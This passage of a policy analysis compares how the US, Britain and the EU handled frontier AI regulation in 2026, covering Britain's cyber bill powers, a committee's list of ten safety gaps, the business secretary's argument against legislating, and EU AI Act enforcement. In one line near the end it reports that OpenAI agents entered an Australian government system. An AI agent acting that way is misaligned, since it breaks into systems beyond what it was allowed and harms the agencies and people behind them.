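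The clearest Republican convert was Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan. He said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. But Michigan was closely divided and its public worried about AI, so his change of mind also fits the salience hypothesis. Among Democrats, Trahan is a better example of a convert, because she accepted preemption after learning what Mythos could do, even though this hurt her somewhat within her party.

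In response to the threat, officials in Trump's administration who had treated AI safety mainly as an obstacle to growth set up cyber reviews and then restricted Anthropic's models. Trump still did not accept legal duties on developers. Belief in the threat also depended partly on party in 2026, with most of the alarm in Congress coming from Democrats.

Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that the shock was too small. The known intrusions killed nobody, and some may have failed. Solender observed that Congress tends to cooperate after crises, and cited the bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. A cyberattack that cut off hospitals or emptied bank accounts would be much harder for a president to call a hoax.

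That reply may well be right, but then-President Joe Biden supported all three of Solender's laws. They show that some legislators from the opposing party will join in after a crisis, which was already happening in 2026, but not that a president who opposes a law will give way. The reply also needs a limit, or its supporters could explain every failure to act by saying the shock was too small. The FRONTIER Act's definition could provide that limit. If a frontier model contributed to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and Trump still vetoed a testing law, the security hypothesis would have failed in the US.

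Even a shock of that size might not produce a testing law. A president who already claims enough power over AI companies could respond with another order like the one in June. The case for testing before release would be strong if an American company's model had caused the damage, but if attackers had used a Chinese model, many Republicans would probably conclude that the US needed to build faster.

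## 2026 in the UK and the EU: security powers, enforcement and reliance on American models

In 2026 Britain's Labour government declined to pass a general law on frontier developers, while the European Commission, whose president comes from the centre-right, gained the power to fine them and have their models withdrawn. This is the opposite of what one would expect from party alone. Both had seen the same incidents and depended largely on the same American companies, so comparing them helps separate the effect of party from those of existing law and market size.

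### From Starmer to Burnham

*The Guardian* reported in September 2026 that work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed late in Keir Starmer's government. Andy Burnham, who took over in July, therefore inherited Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules but no bill to implement it.

Burnham also kept the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had answered MPs' questions on 8 July, nine days before Labour declared Burnham leader, in the session published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Burnham brought Narayan into the Cabinet, though he had needed persuading that AI deserved its own cabinet minister, according to Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026). Narayan now speaks for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former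 government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham. Breese reported that Burnham also told his party conference he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code".

None of these changes lets the state require more of developers. At the same conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He reasoned that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought he was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit but probably not a criminal charge, and can avoid both by buying licences.

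British copyright law also does little to restrict models trained abroad, including most of those that worry ministers. Getty Images had to drop its claim that Stability AI unlawfully trained an image generator in Britain, because there was no evidence that the training took place there.

By 12 October Narayan was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". In the same Cabinet Office announcement, he told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though he had no legal power to stop them.

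At the end of November, Burnham confirmed that a cyberattack, probably using AI tools, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which has the largest budget in Whitehall. He warned that AI could outpace human control, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He proposed a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. But "principles are not laws", as Khan put it, and Burnham did not commit to a new law.

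According to the security hypothesis, Britain should have tightened its rules that autumn. Ministers did ask Parliament for new powers, but in a bill on cyber security.

### Powers in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the rules that protect essential services such as energy, water and health. It would also cover data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. A regulated company would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller one within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would have to report some breaches even if no service had failed. These duties apply to companies that run services, not to those that build models, so on their own they would leave Britain at level 1 of the stringency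 scale.

Ministers added two wider powers to the Bill as it went through Parliament. The first, published on 24 August, would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular technology supplier, or to disable or remove products they already use. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explained that the government had adapted powers once used to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G networks and given them fewer safeguards. Ministers would publish the name of the company that received the order but would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy of the order.

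Labour was extending the Huawei powers that a Conservative government had created in 2021. The new version isn't specifically about AI, but a minister who thought a model dangerous could presumably order a power company to stop using it. Such an order, like the American export order against Anthropic in June, could badly hurt a developer without raising the country's score.

The second power concerned AI directly. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that he wanted essential services to be better protected against AI cyberattacks and loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He was considering how companies could report near misses as well as incidents, and how others could learn from them. The government tabled its amendment a week later.

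Smith saw a much larger power in it, which would work in steps:

1. An energy company or data centre uses an AI model, possibly one that it has built on a freely downloadable model.
2. The model's developer, wherever it is based, comes within the law as a "critical supplier".
3. Ministers can then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests.
4. If the developer refuses, they can impose sanctions.

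The second step is the least certain. Under the Bill as the government introduced it in 2025, a regulator could designate a supplier as critical only if that supplier directly supplied a regulated company and an incident could seriously disrupt an essential service. OpenAI is clearly a supplier to a company that pays it for a model, but a company that downloads a Chinese model for free may have no dealings with the developer. British ministers could tell that company to stop using the model, but they would struggle to make a developer in China test it.

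Much also depends on secondary legislation, which ministers would write after consulting industry, as Telecompaper noted. They could use the clause to learn from incidents, as they said they wanted to, or to order tests, as Smith feared, or they could leave it unused. Smith's complaint about the timing was fair, because ministers tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left peers and MPs little chance to examine it.

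*Alex Sobel's amendment*, from the Labour backbencher, went further and proposed letting ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency.

| Proposal | Whom it would reach | Strongest power | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| August supplier power | Companies in critical sectors, and their suppliers indirectly | Make a customer stop using a product | None, as it is not a rule on developers |
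| October AI clause, as ministers described it | Essential services, and possibly developers | Find out about incidents and near misses | 2 if it covers developers |
| October AI clause, as Smith read it | Developers whose models essential services use | Inspect developers and order tests | 3 |
| Sobel's amendment | Data centres and the AI systems in them | Shut systems down in an emergency | 4 for models running in Britain |

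Sobel's power would be strong but easy to escape, because a model running in an American data centre could keep serving British customers or attacking British targets.

None of this was law in the first week of December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December.

### Ten gaps and a refusal

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The table sets each gap beside the nearest EU rule.

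| Gap in Britain | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Partial: companies that sign the code of practice set their own limits |
| No statutory access to models | The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partial: signatories normally use outside evaluators |
| Too little control over training, containment and use inside the company | Partial: developers must protect their models against theft |
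| No safety evidence before release | Partial: signatories usually send a report by the time of release |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Developers must report serious incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights | Partial: the most capable open models face the same testing duties |
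| Weak liability and redress | Partial: updated product liability rules cover software from December 2026, but the Commission dropped its AI liability proposal |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |

The EU at least partly answers all ten, though several of its answers depend on companies signing the voluntary code. The committee thought Britain might need to combine five approaches rather than simply copy the EU: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

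Members also argued that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, or that anyone acts when AISI and the company disagree about the model's safety. The second problem is more serious, because a company that is confident in its own tests may willingly share a model and then ignore what AISI finds.

The report is better evidence of a division within Labour than of Conservative support for a power to halt models. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, while the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats have two each. A select committee can adopt a report by majority vote, so this one could have adopted it without Conservative support. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, is a Labour MP, as is Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, who rejected a frontier AI law 18 days after the report was published.

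According to Constantin, Reynolds thought that making independent testing before release compulsory would be counter-productive. That same week the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for such testing to become the norm. Burnham's principles included independent verification, and his government was paying AISI to do it, so Reynolds was objecting to compulsion, as Rishi Sunak had in 2023. But his main reason, Britain's weak position relative to the companies and the US, was new.

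### The access argument

Reynolds's case against legislating can be set out in four steps:

1. Britain depends on frontier models that American companies build.
2. If Parliament imposed a legal duty, the companies might delay or withhold their models, or Washington might ask them to.
3. Britain would lose more from this than it would gain from the duty.
4. Britain should therefore not legislate alone.

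"Access" has two meanings here. Reynolds was worried about losing the models that British companies and public services use. Officials were also worried that AISI could lose the chance to test models before they go on sale. A developer could withdraw either kind of access and keep providing the other.

The first premise is largely true. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted that companies in the US and China, beyond Parliament's reach, develop most of the leading models. The government now also relies on frontier AI for its own cyber defence, with pilots in 18 departments, according to Narayan. Britain could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, but these are hard to control and tend to lag behind the best American ones.

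### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Smith reported that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had found that 7 per cent of companies' model releases in the US reached Britain later or not at all. The figure for the EU was 11 per cent.

These figures give limited support to Smith's warning against regulation. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot have caused it to miss 7 per cent of releases. Companies also hold products back because of data protection rules, a shortage of computing power or a plan to launch in stages. The EU missed four more releases in every 100 than Britain did, which is a rough guide to the effect of its additional rules, of which the AI Act is only one. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold new versions of its Llama models from the EU, mainly because of uncertainty about data protection.

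The figure for a British version of the AI Act could be higher than the EU's, because a company loses fewer customers by skipping Britain. A count of releases also gives a late video tool the same weight as a late hacking model. In October researchers using OpenAI's tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. If attackers get such a tool before British defenders do, even a fortnight's delay could do serious damage.

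Recent events give better evidence than these averages. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release. It had reversed that request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the *Telegraph*. Narayan told Parliament the next day that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access, including at a gathering King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland. By then AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

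Britain had no frontier AI law when Washington made its request, so avoiding legislation had not protected AISI. The technology deal that the two countries signed in September 2025 had not protected it either. The deal was a non-binding memorandum that promised, among other things, closer work between AISI and its American counterpart. The US suspended it that December in a trade dispute partly over Britain's tax on digital services.

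Reynolds's supporters can draw the opposite lesson from the same episode. The Trump administration, which dislikes foreign rules on American technology, cut off early testing for reasons of its own, and a British law would give it another reason. They could add that Narayan recovered access through friendly talks, which a new law might have soured. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as following a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

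So the second premise is plausible, with Washington a greater danger than the companies. It still does not settle the argument, because the third premise depends on how likely a loss is. A government should legislate if

B > q × L,

where B is the benefit of the law, L is the harm from losing access and q is how much the law raises the probability of losing it. Suppose L is 100. If q is 4 per cent, the law needs a benefit of only 4 to be worthwhile, but if q is 50 per cent it needs a benefit of 50. GovAI's figures suggest a low value of q for ordinary releases, while the dispute over AISI suggests that q may be much higher when Washington is involved. Reynolds argued that the risk was real. He would also have to show that it was large compared with the benefits of testing, and the committee's list of gaps suggests that those benefits are considerable.

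The word "alone" in the conclusion is also questionable. South Korea has had a law of this kind in force since January 2026, though Reynolds told the BBC that no single country could pass one. The law puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, although South Korea has suspended fines for at least a year. Illinois, with fewer than 13 million people, requires independent audits. Its advantage over Britain is that American companies can hardly withdraw from part of their home market. But Britain would be joining other places that regulate frontier developers, including the whole EU.

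### Setting the terms of sale

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign carmakers and drug companies meet British standards though Parliament does not control their factories. A frontier AI law could likewise make safety evidence a condition of sale.

How well this works depends on how much companies want British customers. Britain has about 69 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a threat to exclude a company from the British market is much weaker than the same threat from the EU. Parliament could make compliance easier by accepting the evidence that developers already prepare for the EU. A company that has already tested a model for the EU would then have little reason to leave the British market rather than share the results.

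This would not satisfy everyone who wants a British law. Ministers would depend on tests designed in Brussels, which might be awkward for a country that left the EU to make its own rules. It could also anger the US government even if it cost the companies almost nothing.

Terms of sale protect people in Britain who buy a model, but a criminal in another country can still attack a British hospital with a model that nobody sells in Britain. Neither politician's argument deals with this further limit. When OpenAI agents entered an Australian government system in June, their entry did not depend on Australia having bought them. Testing before release would help against such attacks only if the developer applied the results everywhere, and a large market is more likely than a small one to get a developer to do that.

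### What the EU delayed and what it enforced

In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, which set fixed start dates for the high-risk rules: December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed tying the start dates to technical standards.

The main duties on frontier developers stayed in force. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the duties apply most fully to newer models, which are generally more capable.

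On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can use four main tools:

1. It can require documents and information from the developer.
2. If that is not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the model and even its source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
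4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

A large developer would take that seriously, but one that expects a model to earn several billion might still take the risk. Withdrawal from a market of 450 million people would usually be the greater threat.

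The Commission has put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Asking questions requires few staff, and the Commission can fine a developer solely for giving a false answer to a formal request. The Commission's main weakness is a shortage of staff. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to Stan's article. If divided equally among eight large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Mistral), that team would provide four or five people for each.

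AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, which gives Britain nearly three times as many people to examine frontier models as the EU has. Unlike the EU, however, Britain has no right to access those models. The EU is three levels higher on the stringency scale, but AISI may well know more about the latest models.

Criticism from the European centre-right put little pressure on the Commission to spare frontier developers. Friedrich Merz called for lighter high-risk rules mainly for European manufacturers, and Axel Voss defended the AI liability proposal mainly on behalf of people harmed by AI.

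### The Paris Call and the G20

International agreement would remove Reynolds's objection to acting alone. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

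The Call is a level 1 agreement whose terms for OpenAI and Anthropic are less demanding than existing EU law. It might still help countries without such a law if companies send them alerts too. President Macron, who promoted the Call, also preferred voluntary measures for foundation models in 2023. His centrism is a poor predictor of that preference.

Burnham hopes to do better at the G20. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also identified an opportunity for British leadership, but argued that Britain would need the support of both the US and China.

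Trump's hostility to global regulation makes that condition a problem for Reynolds. If Britain will act only as part of an agreement that includes the US, Trump in practice has a veto over British law. A government that wanted binding rules could instead seek a smaller agreement with the EU, Canada and others, whose combined market would be too large for most companies to give up.

### Party against the other explanations

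The table compares the main explanations for why Britain declined to legislate while the EU enforced.

| Factor | UK | EU | How well it explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Labour government | Centre-right Commission president, with several parties sharing power | Badly, as it predicts the reverse |
| Inherited law | None on frontier developers | The AI Act, adopted in 2024 | Well |
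| Market size | About 69 million people | About 450 million people | Fairly well |
| Dependence on American models | High | High, despite Mistral | Badly, as both depend on them |
| Early access at risk | AISI's tests before release | Mostly reports that the law requires | Partly |

Dependence on American models is central to Reynolds's argument, but it cannot explain much of the difference between the UK and the EU on its own, because the EU relies on them too. Dependence matters more when combined with market size, since a small market that needs foreign models has less bargaining power than a large one that needs them equally.

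Inherited law probably matters most, as it did in 2025. The EU treaties make the Commission responsible for overseeing the application of EU law, so von der Leyen did not need to favour strict AI rules to start enforcing them. Her second Commission focuses on competitiveness and probably would not have proposed the frontier duties if they had not already existed.

The EU has no governing party and its laws are compromises, so its enforcement should not be counted as a victory for the right. Those facts do not explain the conduct of Labour, which had a large majority and its own manifesto promise. Defenders of the partisan hypothesis would do better to look for party effects in how the Commission uses its discretion. Commissioners decide how many staff to assign, which companies to investigate and how large a fine to seek, and a centre-right Commission might use strict powers leniently. That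 could explain the team of 36, but so could a shortage of money or qualified applicants.

In Britain, the sharper division in 2026 was between Labour ministers and Labour backbenchers. Byrne and Sobel wanted powers that Reynolds opposed, much as Democratic legislators in California and New York passed stricter bills than their governors would accept. Ministers would be blamed if British hospitals lost access to a model, while backbenchers can press for a law without negotiating with Washington. Conservative ministers would have faced the same difficulty, which is one reason to doubt that they would have legislated had they been in government.

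The evidence for the security hypothesis is mixed in this period. Ministers responded to AI-enabled attacks by seeking powers over suppliers and incidents, building partly on a Conservative law. But warnings from the prime minister and the head of MI6 did not persuade the business secretary to support compulsory tests. If the cyber bill passes, its secondary legislation will help show whether ministers act on their warnings, because they could use it to write binding rules for at least some developers without another Act of Parliament.
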